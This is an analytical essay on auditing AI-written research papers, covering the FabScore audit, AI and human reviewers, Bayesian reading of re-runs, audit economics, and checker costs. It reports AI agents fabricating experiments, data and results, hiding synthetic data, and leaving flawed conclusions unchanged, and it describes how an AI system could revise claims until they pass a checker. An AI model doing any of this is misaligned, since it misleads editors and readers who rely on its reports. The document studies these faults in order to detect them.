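Experiment fabrication was the most common type, with 1,174 of the 1,479 fabricated claims, compared with 206 for results and 99 for data. Chen and colleagues also had a language model sort these claims by cause. In 45% of the experiment fabrications, a simulation or a typed-in value had replaced part of the experiment. In 65% of the data fabrications, the code used synthetic data where the paper described real data. These two groups make up about 40% of all fabricated claims and come close to fabrication in the everyday sense. Many of the others look more like mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a software bug. Most result fabrications (86%) contradicted files the system had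 saved, so a final check against those files would have caught them.

Chen and colleagues suggest that AI systems take shortcuts when an idea is too complex for them to implement. The systems may also take shortcuts because they have to deliver a paper whatever happens. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline* gives some evidence on this second explanation.

That 2026 paper, on a system for high-energy astrophysics research, cites an experiment in which agents could report a failure. The share of runs with undisclosed synthetic data then fell to 3.2%, but 55.6% of runs still used synthetic data. Being able to report failure therefore seems to make agents more open about using synthetic data without stopping them from using it. Agents may also fail to act on problems they notice. In another study the paper cites, the agent found a flaw during its own review in 82.5% of the analyses and reported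 the conclusion unchanged.

### Fabrication rates by source

Of the 6,978 claims in the 144 papers, FabScore verified 50.0%, could not verify 28.8% and classed 21.2% as fabricated. The rates varied widely by source:

| Source | Papers | Claims | Verified | Unverifiable | Fabricated | Papers with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 30 | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
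| MLR-Agent (2025) | 30 | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted (2025) | 27 | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected (2025) | 27 | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS (2026) | 30 | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

Unlike the papers produced by the fully automated systems AI Scientist, MLR-Agent and FARS, the Agents4Science papers had human help. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), who organised the conference, describe it in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*. AI agents were the main authors and reviewers, with people as co-authors and co-reviewers. AI reviewers narrowed the submissions to 80, and human reviewers then helped choose the final 48, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I*. Chen and colleagues audited all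 27 accepted papers with available code and a sample of 27 rejected ones.

The last column depends partly on how many results a paper reports, because one bad number is enough for a paper to be counted. Accepted Agents4Science papers had about 90 claims each, while MLR-Agent's had about 18. Half of MLR-Agent's papers and about half of its claims contained a fabrication, which suggests that most of the numbers in an affected paper were bad. This is plausible because one typed-in measure can spoil a whole column of a table.

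FabScore found that 11.7% of claims in the accepted conference papers were fabricated, against 53.6% in the rejected ones, but it could not check most of the claims in the accepted papers. Among the claims it could settle, 37% were fabricated in the accepted papers and 64% in the rejected ones. At least one fabricated claim appeared in 16 of the 27 accepted papers and 22 of the 27 rejected ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Acceptance may therefore be a sign of better work, but it did not guarantee that the reported numbers were real.

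FARS, the newest system, had by far the lowest rates. Chen and colleagues credit its more advanced models and its division of the work among several agents. But newer models cannot explain the whole pattern, because AI Scientist is the oldest source and had the second-lowest share of affected papers. AI Scientist works from code templates and fixed datasets, so it has less to invent, and FabScore found no data fabrication in its papers. MLR-Agent has no such template and uses a single agent. The sources also differ in their models and research topics, so the audit cannot show which difference matters most.

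Chen and colleagues did not run FabScore on papers by people, so we can't conclude from their results that AI-written papers are worse than human ones. Iversen and colleagues found about seven discrepancies per paper in their audit of NeurIPS papers, but that figure isn't directly comparable because they counted incomplete code, which FabScore does not count as fabrication.

### How many fabrications FabScore missed

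To test FabScore, six people with experience in AI research checked the claims it had flagged as fabricated in 30 of the papers. Two of them examined each claim independently and then agreed on a verdict. They did this for two versions of the procedure, one using Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other using Codex with GPT-5.4:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 144 | 337 |
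| Confirmed by people | 142 | 270 |
| Precision | 98.6% | 80.1% |
| Correct type, among confirmed claims | 83.8% | 92.2% |

Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for the full audit because it made so few false accusations. In most of Codex's 67 false accusations, the human reviewers thought there was too little evidence to decide. The precision of both versions may be slightly overstated, because the reviewers could see the agent's verdict and explanation, which might have inclined them to agree.

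People checked only the flagged claims, since looking for every fabrication by hand would have taken too long. The study therefore has no figure for recall, the share of real fabrications that FabScore caught. But the comparison between the two agents gives a rough upper limit. People confirmed 270 fabrications that Codex had found in the 30 papers, so Claude Code's 142 can be at most 53% of the total. (This assumes that the two agents divided the papers into claims in much the same way.)

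The overall rate of 21.2% is therefore probably too low. If Claude Code missed the same share in all 144 papers, the true rate would be about 40%, and some of the claims it marked as verified or could not settle would be fabricated. Thirty papers are too few for a firm estimate, but the high precision does not mean that a paper without flags is sound.

### What reviewers miss when they read only the text

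Chen and colleagues also checked whether the conference's AI reviewers had noticed the same problems. The reviewers criticised only 142 (13.8%) of the 1,027 fabricated claims that FabScore had found in 38 of the Agents4Science papers. They caught about half of the data fabrications and a third of the result fabrications, but only a tenth of the experiment fabrications, which are usually visible only in the code. Of the 49 reviews in which the reviewer identified a fabrication, 63% did so by spotting a contradiction within the paper and only 4% by comparing the paper with its code.

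The comparison somewhat underrates the reviewers. A review received credit for a claim only if it criticised that particular claim. If a typed-in measure had produced 30 numbers in a table, a reviewer who objected to the measure in general terms might have received little or no credit. The comparison also leaves out any real problems that the reviewers found and FabScore missed. Even so, the result agrees with the experiment by Luo and colleagues, in which a checker did no better than chance until it had the code and logs.

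AI reviewers can do better when the weakness is visible in the text. AI as Normal Technology reports that in the CRUX study, the agents' own AI reviews raised many of the issues that the experts later raised. These were mostly about small datasets and weak designs, which the papers described openly.

In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) had people read the AI-written papers that automated reviewers had accepted. They gave six AI-scientist systems, including Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2, short specifications of eight outstanding papers from ICML 2025. The systems produced 45 manuscripts, eight of which were too short to review. Automated reviewers accepted ten of the other 37, five of them from Agent Laboratory and none from AI Scientist-v2.

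Three people then reviewed each accepted paper, knowing that an AI system had written it. They reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews, although the study's abstract could give the impression that this is the share of papers. If there were 30 reviews, about 18 reported such claims, and they could have covered anywhere from six to all ten papers. One accepted paper still had placeholders instead of the names of its dataset and measures. All three reviewers gave it the lowest rating.

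Human reviewers may have missed fabrications too. One of the six systems, CycleResearcher, writes papers without running any experiments, so any experimental results in them could not have come from its own work. Yet reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 33% of their reviews of its papers, the lowest rate of the four systems that had papers accepted. The samples are tiny, and some of the papers may have made few experimental claims. Gaddipati and colleagues did not check the experiments behind any of the manuscripts, so they cannot say how much the reviewers missed. The systems also ran on models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now well out of date.

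### A journal whose reviewers run the code

A much larger collection of AI-written papers appeared in November 2026. The website alphaXiv, which had helped organise the ICML reproduction challenge, let 936 agents from 35 laboratories work on a shared platform for 12 weeks. People set the broad themes, models and budgets, and the agents chose their own hypotheses, ran computational experiments, criticised one another's work in chat rooms, and published 936 papers with code and data. The organisers' report had not been peer reviewed when Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) described it, and the laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened.

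Two AI judges scored 202 of the papers against comparable preprints by people, without knowing which were which. The Russian article *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* gives the average scores out of 10:

| | Agents' papers | Human preprints |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
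| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

Times Higher Education goes too far in presenting this as evidence that the agents did more rigorous research than people. The judges were language models and seem to have rated only the text, and the study found that agents overlooked errors in experimental code when evaluation relied on the manuscript. A high score for rigour therefore shows only that a paper reads as rigorous, and the paper with the invented 85.5% success rate might have scored well too. The novelty scores also understate the difference in originality, since 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' papers.

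In the final week, one laboratory started the *Journal of Agent Research*, with agents as authors, editors and reviewers. The reviewers read the code as well as the manuscript and reran experiments on the original data, which the study says caught flaws that text-only AI review had missed. Báo Mới reports that the main conclusion changed in 77 of 156 cases when important criticisms were checked by running the code and examining the data.

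The article does not say whether those were the papers' conclusions or the reviewers'. Either about half of the papers in question had a main finding that failed the check, or about half of the criticisms were wrong. Both would be strong reasons to run the code before accepting or rejecting a paper. But the 156 cases all involved an important criticism, so the result does not mean that half of the 936 papers were wrong.

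The organisers have released the manuscripts, code, data and reviews, so other researchers could run FabScore on the 202 papers that the AI judges scored and see whether papers with high marks for rigour contain fewer fabrications.

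## What a successful or failed re-run proves

Benchmarks and campaigns count successes across many papers, but an editor with one re-run of one paper needs to know how much the outcome should change their confidence in the result. The editor can calculate this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, after estimating how common sound results are and how often the agent reproduces sound results and unsound ones. The numbers in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

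### Why a failure is weak evidence

Call a result sound if the authors did the experiment they describe and an independent team that repeated it would get about the same answer. Suppose that 80% of results are sound, and that an agent reproduces 41% of the sound ones and 5% of the unsound ones. (The 41% is DeepSeek's success rate on the RECLAIM papers with code, data and weights, borrowed here as a plausible value.) In 1,000 papers, the outcomes would be:

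| | Sound | Unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reproduces the result | 328 | 10 | 338 |
| Agent fails | 472 | 190 | 662 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Bayes' rule does the same sum with probabilities:

P(sound | success) = (0.8 × 0.41) / (0.8 × 0.41 + 0.2 × 0.05) = 0.328 / 0.338 ≈ 97%

P(sound | failure) = (0.8 × 0.59) / (0.8 × 0.59 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.472 / 0.662 ≈ 71%

A success raises the probability that a paper is sound from 80% to 97%, but a failure lowers it only to 71%, because this agent fails on most sound papers too. A stronger agent would mainly make failures more informative. If it reproduced 90% of the sound results, it would fail on 80 sound papers and 190 unsound ones, so a failure would lower the probability to 80/270, or about 30%. A success would raise it to 99%, compared with 97% for the current agent.

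Running a weak agent a second time helps little. If the second failure were independent of the first, it would lower the probability from 71% to 61%. But if both runs failed because the authors never uploaded a dataset, the second failure would provide no new evidence.

The probability after a successful re-run also depends on the starting figure of 80%. If only 10% of results were sound, a success by the original agent would raise the probability to 48%. In genetics, most of the links once reported between genes and diseases did not hold up. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey in which only six of 166 associations studied three or more times replicated consistently. The paper extends John Ioannidis's *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, which calculates the chance that a finding is true from its prior probability,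 the study's statistical power and the significance level. Replication raises that chance, but one success may not be enough when the starting probability is low. An editor who receives a batch of papers from an untested AI-scientist system should probably start well below 80%.

The 5% is the least certain number because it depends on what kind of check the agent does. If the agent only re-runs the authors' code, it will repeat any mistake in that code and get the same result. If unsound results also reproduced 41% of the time, a success would leave the probability unchanged at 80%. *Statistics in Service of Metascience* gives the extreme case of a method that returns the same constant whatever the data. Its result is 100% reproducible, but false unless the constant happens to be right. The AI-written paper described earlier, with its invented success rate of about 85%, came close to this.

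Some researchers treat failed replications much more harshly. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* quotes a group who called findings that do not replicate "worse than fairy tales". In response, it argues formally that even a true result has a reproducibility rate below 100% when studies use limited samples and involve chance. That is correct, but for a large effect the rate can be close enough to 100% that a failure in a competent replication would be serious evidence against the result.

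### Twenty useless methods

Researchers can also get an unsound result by trying many things and reporting the luckiest. Suppose someone tries 20 useless ways of training the bird classifier and tests each at the 5% level, which means that a useless method has a 5% chance of looking significantly better than the old one. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one apparent success is:

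1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

In practice, variants tested on the same photographs tend to be lucky or unlucky together, so the chance would be somewhat lower.

The researcher then writes a paper about the winner and releases its code, data and random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. Anyone who runs this package on similar software and hardware will get the published accuracy. But on a fresh sample of photographs, the useless method would look significantly better again only about 5% of the time. The re-run therefore confirms that the program produced the published number, without showing that the method works.

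A classifier can score well because its training happened to go well or because the method happens to suit the particular photographs in the test set. Training it again with new seeds removes only the first kind of luck. With 1,000 test photographs, the second kind typically adds more than a point of accuracy, however many seeds are tried.

A positive result can be very weak evidence if the researcher ran other tests and didn't report them. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of working, and a single test comes out positive for 80% of working ideas and 5% of useless ones. If the researcher ran one test, a positive result raises the probability that the idea works to 94%. If the researcher ran up to 20 tests and reported only a positive one, the probability rises to just 61%, because nearly every working idea and 64% of useless ones would produce at least one positive result.

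A reader who knew about all 20 attempts could demand a stricter threshold. Lowering it from 5% to 0.25% would bring the chance of at least one false success back down to about 5%. But papers rarely report the number of attempts. *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking* (2020) cites a survey of American psychologists in which 46% of respondents admitted to selectively reporting studies that had "worked". Both AI-scientist systems tested at Carnegie Mellon favoured experiments with good test scores, and such systems can run far more attempts than a psychologist.

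### Which check exposes which fault

The table shows how likely each check is to expose each of five common faults. The entries are inferences from how the checks work, because no study has measured all 25 combinations. "New data" means applying the authors' finished model or method to data they did not have. The last column assumes that the log is complete and honest and that someone compares it with the paper.

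| Fault | Same code and seed | New seeds | Reimplementation | New data | Trace log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented number | Usually | Usually | Usually | Sometimes | Usually |
| Code differs from the paper | No | No | Usually | Rarely | Usually |
| Data leakage | No | No | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| Selected run | No | Partly | Partly | Usually | Usually |
| Wrong interpretation | No | No | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes |

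Re-running the same code is the cheapest check, but it exposes only invented numbers, and it misses those that someone has typed into the code. Re-running with new random seeds can help catch these, because a trained model's accuracy should vary a little between seeds, so a score that never changes is suspicious.

Reimplementing a method exposes more flaws than re-running the original code, but a mismatch doesn't show where the fault is, and it may be in the agent's own code. A reimplementation also repeats any leak in the dataset itself, such as a photograph that appears in both the training and test sets. Using new data can also fail to expose a leak, because a program that mixes training and test data will do so again if it is retrained on new photographs.

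Wrong interpretation is the hardest fault to expose by re-running a study. Suppose the bird team's classifier is 2.4 points better than the old one, but only because the team trained it for twice as long. The gain would still appear with new seeds, new code and new photographs. Someone who looked for the difference in training time might find it in a log, but the decisive test is a different experiment that gives the old method the same training time.

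The log column overstates what current checkers can catch. Even with the logs and code, the checker that Luo and colleagues tested missed a third of the selected runs. They note that it may also miss faults that leave no trace in the log.

### Cheap experiments make weaker evidence

Economists have studied selective reporting as a problem of persuasion. In *Strategic Private Experimentation*, Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014) model someone who wants a decision-maker to accept a claim that is equally likely to be true or false. One of their examples is a researcher who wants an editor to publish a paper. Each experiment has a fixed cost and a fixed chance of pointing to the right answer. The researcher can hide results but cannot invent them, and the editor never learns how many experiments the researcher ran.

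The editor can still learn something if the researcher sometimes gives up. Each unfavourable result makes the researcher more doubtful about the claim and so less willing to pay for another experiment. Researchers with false claims give up more often, so one who comes back with a favourable result is more likely to have a true claim. If nobody ever gave up, every researcher would eventually get a favourable result, and the editor would learn nothing from it.

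How soon a researcher gives up depends on what publication is worth compared with the cost of an experiment. In the paper's worked examples, each experiment is right seven times out of eight. The last row below applies its general condition to the same case:

| Publication is worth | The researcher gives up after | Probability that the claim is true, given one favourable result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 experiments | 1 failure | 87.5% |
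| 6 experiments | 2 failures | 81% |
| 8 or more experiments | Never | 50% |

The editor sees the same evidence in all three rows, but can ask for more. When publication is worth six experiments, requiring two favourable results raises the probability to 95%. The number required has to grow as experiments get cheaper. If publication were worth 1,000 experiments, the editor would need more than 125 favourable results, and a paper can hold only a limited number. Felgenhauer and Schulte prove that the editor cannot be persuaded once the number required exceeds such a limit, and that when experiments are free no amount of favourable evidence is enough.

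AI-scientist systems push research towards that limit, because one version of The AI Scientist could produce a whole paper for $10 to $15. The model implies that a paper from such a system is weaker evidence than the same paper from a laboratory where each experiment takes a month. The model makes the simplifying assumptions that experiments are independent and that researchers care only about publication, but I see no reason why relaxing them would reverse the conclusion.

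The result depends on researchers being able to hide their failures. With a complete trace log, the editor would also see the unfavourable results, and cheap experiments would become an advantage. Publishing negative findings would also help. Felgenhauer and Schulte find that when either answer to a question is equally publishable, low costs encourage research without weakening the evidence.

There are arguments against forcing researchers to disclose everything. Herresthal (2020) points out that drug companies required to report every trial might run fewer of them, leaving the regulator with weaker evidence. In the model in *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Loerke, 2017), researchers also design their own experiments, and readers get better information when those experiments are private, although they are persuaded less often. Researchers would probably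 adapt to a disclosure rule, but this seems less worrying for machine learning, where a conference can limit their freedom to design a flattering experiment by fixing the test data and the measure in advance.

Stricter standards may also encourage researchers to fake results. *The Face Value of Arguments with and without Manipulation* (Felgenhauer and Xu, 2020) allows for faking, which the 2014 model rules out. A higher threshold makes an honest success harder to find, so an editor who demands more evidence should also check more of it.

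### When misreporting does not pay

Checking every paper may be unnecessary if the risk of a check is enough to deter misreporting. Suppose an author gains g by misreporting a result. The journal audits a share p of papers, and an audit detects misreporting with probability d. An author who is caught loses the gain and pays a further penalty L. The expected payoff from misreporting is:

(1 − pd) × g − pd × L

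This is negative, so that misreporting does not pay, when:

p > g / (d(g + L))

With g = 1, L = 4 and d = 0.8, the journal must audit more than 1/(0.8 × 5), or 25%, of papers. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Change | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|
| None | More than 25% |
| The penalty rises from 4 to 9 | More than 12.5% |
| Detection falls from 80% to 30% | More than 67% |
| Detection falls to 20% or less | Auditing every paper is not enough |
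| The author keeps the gain when caught | More than 31% |

The detection rate depends on the fault. Re-running saved code almost never reveals that the author selected the run from several, so no number of such audits would deter selection. The penalty, L, may also be small. If the journal only rejects the paper and the author can submit it elsewhere, L is close to zero, and even a perfect audit of every paper only removes the gain.

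The condition assumes that authors know the audit and detection rates, weigh gains and losses equally, and cannot predict which papers the journal will audit. It also concerns deliberate misreporting. A penalty cannot deter a mistake the author does not know about, though it might persuade someone submitting an AI-written paper to check it first.

Most importantly, it assumes that audits never accuse honest authors. The checker that Luo and colleagues tested caught 78% of faults but also flagged 30% of sound projects. If a journal punished every flagged author, honest authors would be at risk too, and the required audit rate would rise to 1/(0.78 × 5 − 0.3 × 4), or about 37%. At that rate, about one honest author in nine would be punished. A person therefore has to confirm a flag before the journal acts on it, which adds to the cost of each audit.

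Economists have analysed the problem behind this inequality in more depth. Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) considers a firm that knows its own profits and an investor who can learn them only if the firm pays for verification, such as an audit. The two agree in advance on when to verify. Under the best fixed rule, the firm makes a constant payment when profits are high and is verified only when it reports low profits, the claim it would be tempted to fake. By the same logic, a journal would concentrate its audits on impressive results.

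Townsend also shows that verifying reports of low profits at random can be better than always verifying them. If every such report is verified, a firm with high profits has more than enough reason to be honest, so verifying slightly less often saves money without encouraging lies. This supports random audits, but verification in his model is always accurate, so the model has no equivalent of d.

An agreement in advance matters because a reader who decides case by case may not bother to check. Felgenhauer (2017), in *Endogenous Persuasion with Costly Verification*, models a reader who sees a result for free but must pay to learn how the experiment worked. Readers would have no reason to check if authors sent only good results, but authors would send worthless ones if readers never checked. So whenever persuasion is possible with private experiments, readers check only sometimes and authors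 still send some worthless results. A journal can escape this cycle by committing to an audit rate and keeping to it after misreporting becomes rare. In this model, checking reveals only the experiment the author chose to show, much as re-running released code does.

### If authors can run the checker first

Unlike a human auditor, an automated checker may be available for authors to run before they submit. Honest authors can use the same software that will check their paper to find and fix problems such as a missing file or a number that contradicts its log, which should raise the share of sound papers and reduce false accusations.

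Letting dishonest authors run the checker before submission removes the uncertainty that deters them. If the checker always gives the same verdict on the same paper, an author can revise a false claim until it passes and then submit it without risk. The checker will never catch that paper, so no audit rate is high enough to deter the author. Even if a checker catches 80% of false claims and each new version has an independent chance of being caught, an author who tries ten versions has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one will pass. An AI system could do this without anyone intending to deceive, if its developers reward it for papers that pass.

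Journals could let authors use the basic checks but withhold others, such as new random seeds, fresh test data or a different model as the auditor. Fresh data is the strongest of these, because authors cannot tune a result to unreleased data. Journals could also require authors to submit a log of every pre-submission check, although a dishonest author could run the checker on another computer and omit those runs.

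## What checking costs and whether it can be routine

An agent's attempt to reproduce a paper now typically costs between $2 and $12. A verdict that an editor could act on costs more, because a person still has to investigate the papers the agent flags. Whether checking can become routine depends mainly on how many flags the agent raises and how long each one takes to settle.

### What the published costs cover

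| Source | Task | Average cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CORE-Bench Hard* | Run the authors' code (Opus 4.5 in Claude Code) | $1.94 per paper | Model charges |
| *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Computational Reproducibility Checks* | Reproduce psychology results, with and without code (Claude Opus 4.6) | About $6 per run | Model charges |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | Reproduce one machine-learning result (four agents) | $12.21 per run | Model charges and GPU time |
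| Starace and colleagues | Grade one PaperBench attempt (o3-mini, 2025) | About $66 | Model charges for the judge |

The first two figures leave out the cost of the machines the agents used. The CORE-Bench leaderboard also leaves out the discount that developers give for text a model has recently processed, so the real bill was probably lower. In the psychology test, the median Claude run cost $1.92 with the authors' code and $2.97 without it, but all 70 runs cost about $425, or about $6 each on average. A few runs must have cost far more than the rest, so a budget based on the median would be too small.

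RECLAIM's 396 runs cost $4,835 in total, excluding the cost of the Claude model that audited them. GPU time, which Salunkhe and colleagues priced at $2 per H100-hour, made up 78% of the total. Each run used just under five H100-hours on average and about $2.70 in model charges. The total was low partly because the agents gave up early. If they had used all the available GPU time, that time alone would have cost about $51 per run.

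Dividing the total by the 73 confirmed reproductions gives $66 each. But cost per success is a poor guide for choosing a checker, because it doesn't reflect how many papers the agent fails on. On CORE-Bench, one agent using GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, cost $2.05 for all 45 papers and passed four, or about 50 cents per success. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code cost about $2.50 per success under the same automatic grading. A journal would still want Opus, because the cheaper agent leaves 41 papers unresolved.

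Grading a reproduction attempt can cost more than running one. Starace and colleagues estimated that grading one PaperBench attempt cost $66, more than five times the cost of a RECLAIM run. Their judge graded each requirement separately and took the paper and the relevant files as input each time, and a paper has more than 400 requirements on average. Grading only the code, as in Code-Dev, cost about $10. These are 2025 prices. Grading by a human expert cost even more because it took tens of hours, and even 20 hours at an assumed $60 an hour would cost $1,200.

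A $12 check costs about as much as a paper from the version of The AI Scientist that produced papers for $10 to $15 each. The agents in the CRUX study spent more than $1,000 on each paper, so the same check would have added about 1% to the cost. Checks by people cost far more. Gundersen's team allowed up to 40 hours per study, which comes to up to $2,400 at the same hourly rate.

### The same papers with and without an agent

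These figures describe agents working alone. To find out how much time an agent saves a person, Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomised experiment. Five of the study's authors, all with master's degrees in data science and experience of this kind of work, each tried to reproduce one result from each of ten papers, five by hand and five with GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI. The 50 sessions covered 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Two or three people attempted each paper, at least one by hand and one with the agent.

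People working by hand could search the web but could not use generative AI. The others started the agent with a standard prompt, which told it to ask for help if it was still stuck after two or three tries. Each session could last up to three hours.

Manual sessions lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with the agent. The true ratio is probably higher, because five of the 25 manual sessions hit the three-hour time limit and none of the sessions with the agent did. For example, if a paper would take five hours by hand and 90 minutes with the agent, the true ratio is 3.3, but the limit would reduce the recorded ratio to 2.

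The saving in human effort may be even larger. Once someone had started it, the agent finished 19 of its 25 sessions without help, so the person could in principle have done something else while it ran. In the other six, the help ranged from a small suggestion to a complete change of direction. Participants found the agent most useful for setting up software and running code. It also seems to have recovered better from obstacles. According to an AI-assisted reading of the logs, it at least partly resolved all but two of the 114 it met, while people left 11 of their 60 unresolved.

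Five people are too few to show how much other researchers would gain, and these five knew when they had the agent and had a stake in the study. The papers were also fairly easy to check. The machine-learning papers had won awards, and the team chose only experiments that it expected to run in under 45 minutes. No one had independently verified answers, so the experiment measured speed but not whether people reached the right verdict. Nadgir and colleagues point out that working by hand also teaches a person how the code and data fit together. That knowledge would help someone who later had to decide whether a flagged result was wrong.

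### A budget for 1,000 papers

Suppose a conference checks 1,000 papers at $12 per run. The checker flags 80% of the bad papers and 5% of the sound ones, and a person then spends two hours on each flagged paper, which costs $120 per paper. The $12 is close to RECLAIM's average, but the other numbers are invented.

If 20% of the papers are bad, the checker flags 160 of the 200 bad papers and 40 of the 800 sound ones. The runs cost $12,000 and the 200 flags cost $24,000, for a total of $36,000, or $225 for each bad paper caught. If only 2% are bad, it flags 16 of the 20 bad papers and 49 of the 980 sound ones. The total falls to $19,800, but the cost per bad paper caught rises to about $1,240, and three in four flags are false.

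In general, the cost per catch is:

(r + h × (p × d + (1 − p) × f)) / (p × d)

Here r is the cost of a run, h is the cost of investigating a flag, p is the share of papers that are bad, and d and f are the shares of bad and sound papers, respectively, that the checker flags. The next table uses the same costs for two less accurate checkers. One has the overall accuracy of the checker that Luo's team tested with code and logs. The other flags every paper it fails to reproduce, with the failure rates from the illustration of Bayes' rule (95% for unsound results and 59% for sound ones).

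| Checker | Bad papers | Flags | False flags | Total cost | Cost per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 80% of bad, 5% of sound | 20% | 200 | 20% | $36,000 | $225 |
| | 2% | 65 | 75% | $19,800 | $1,240 |
| Flags 78% of bad, 30% of sound | 20% | 396 | 61% | $59,500 | $380 |
| | 2% | 310 | 95% | $49,200 | $3,150 |
| Flags every failed run | 20% | 662 | 71% | $91,400 | $480 |
| | 2% | 597 | 97% | $83,700 | $4,400 |

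Having a person spend two hours on every paper would cost $120,000. Even if that person caught every bad paper, each catch would cost $600 if 20% of papers were bad and $6,000 if 2% were. All three checkers cost less than that, but the one that flags every failed run saves only about a fifth per catch when bad papers are common. Nearly all of its cost is for the time people spend on failed runs, most of which are the agent's fault.

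The $120, which assumes two hours per flag, is probably the most fragile assumption. Two hours might be enough to confirm that a table contradicts a log file, but not to find out why a model trained from scratch scored three points too low. If each flag took 40 hours, a catch in the first row would cost about $3,080 instead of $225. The randomised experiment suggests that an agent might halve the two hours, which would reduce the cost from $225 to $150. Halving the price of a run would reduce it only to about $190.

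The budget also leaves out the cost of errors in checking, which nobody has estimated. In the first row, 40 bad papers pass unnoticed and 40 teams of honest authors have to answer a false accusation.

### Reading the repository before running it

Many runs fail for reasons that are visible before anyone runs the code, such as a missing file. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReproRepo*, tested how many of these problems an agent can find just by reading. Many researchers post their code on GitHub, a website where users can report problems with it. The benchmark has 1,149 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, and 7,553 problems that users reported there.

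The agent received the paper and its code, but not the reports. It had no web access and could not run the code. If the authors had already dealt with a report, the agent received the code as it stood just before someone filed that report. The agent listed the obstacles it expected a user to meet, most likely first, and a language model compared the first ten with the real reports.

On the ICLR 2026 papers, the results were:

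| Agent | Cost per run | Papers with an exact match | Papers with at least a related match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini in Codex | $0.22 | 33.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code | $0.29 | 47.6% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | $1.26 | 59.7% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | $4.07 | 52.0% | 86.5% |

A paper counts in the last two columns if the agent anticipated at least one of its reported problems. In a related match, the agent might notice that model weights are missing but name the wrong file. GPT-5.5 matched 25.4% of individual reports exactly and 58.1% at least loosely. GPT-5.5 was also the judge, which might have raised its score a little.

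The agents were good at spotting missing files, broken imports and settings that differed from the paper. They were worse at spotting crashes late in a run and code that finishes normally but produces a wrong number. Wrong numbers matter most when checking whether a result is true, so reading the code cannot replace running it. Without access to the paper, GPT-5.5's exact matches fell from 59.7% to 50.7% of papers, because some problems can only be identified by comparison with what the paper describes.

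Li and colleagues report a false-positive rate of at most 3.5%, but this does not show how often an agent used as a first screen would criticise a sound repository. They took reported problems that the original authors had since fixed, gave the agent the repaired code, and counted how often it still reported the same problem. Every paper in the benchmark had at least one real report, and the agents were supposed to list problems, so they would presumably list some for almost any paper.

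Those extra findings may be right. Li and colleagues examined 89 papers where the agent's first finding did not match the only human report, and found concrete evidence for a plausible problem in all 89. Most of the problems were instructions that did not match the files, missing software requirements, or missing materials. Only three were mismatches between the paper's experimental procedure and the code. So the agents mostly found reasons a stranger would struggle to run the code, which is useful but gives little indication of whether the result is right.

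It is probably best to send such a list to the authors before anyone pays for a run. Reading 1,000 repositories with GPT-5.5 would cost about $1,260. If each false flag costs $120, the reading pays for itself once it prevents 11 of them. The agent would then run the repaired code, and a person would check only the remaining discrepancies. Chen and colleagues built FabScore to work in much the same order. A conference should still have the agent run the code from tidy repositories, because it can produce wrong numbers.

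### Making the second check cheaper

Much of an agent's work on a paper goes into installing software and finding the right script, and the next agent has to repeat it. *Paper2Agent* (Miao, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this work once and saves the result. One agent sets up the software, another turns the paper's main methods into small tools, and a third tests each tool against the results of the original code. When the outputs match, the system locks the tool so that later users always run the same code. Any compatible language model can then call the tools with new data.

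The main example is AlphaGenome, a model that predicts how changes in DNA affect gene activity. The system built 22 tools for it in about three hours on a laptop, without human help. An agent with these tools correctly answered all 15 questions from the AlphaGenome tutorial and all 15 on new cases. Claude Code with the original repository correctly answered nine of the tutorial questions and 12 of those on new cases. The agent with the tools was about 3.2 times as fast as Claude Code on the new cases.

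At that speed, a ten-minute query would take about three minutes, so it would take roughly 26 queries to save the three hours spent building the tools. Building them makes sense for a method that many people want to apply or test again, but not for a paper that someone will check once. The tests compare the tools with the original code, so a locked tool preserves any mistake in that code, though it makes the method faster to try on new data.

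One case shows why a person still has to judge the output. The AlphaGenome paper linked a DNA variant that affects cholesterol mainly to two genes, CELSR2 and PSRC1. The new agent picked a third, SORT1. Miao and colleagues present this as a strength, because users can easily revisit a published conclusion. But the AlphaGenome model scored the paper's two genes slightly higher than SORT1, while separate data on liver tissue linked the variant most strongly to SORT1. The evidence does not settle which gene matters most, so a checker would be wrong to record the disagreement as an error.

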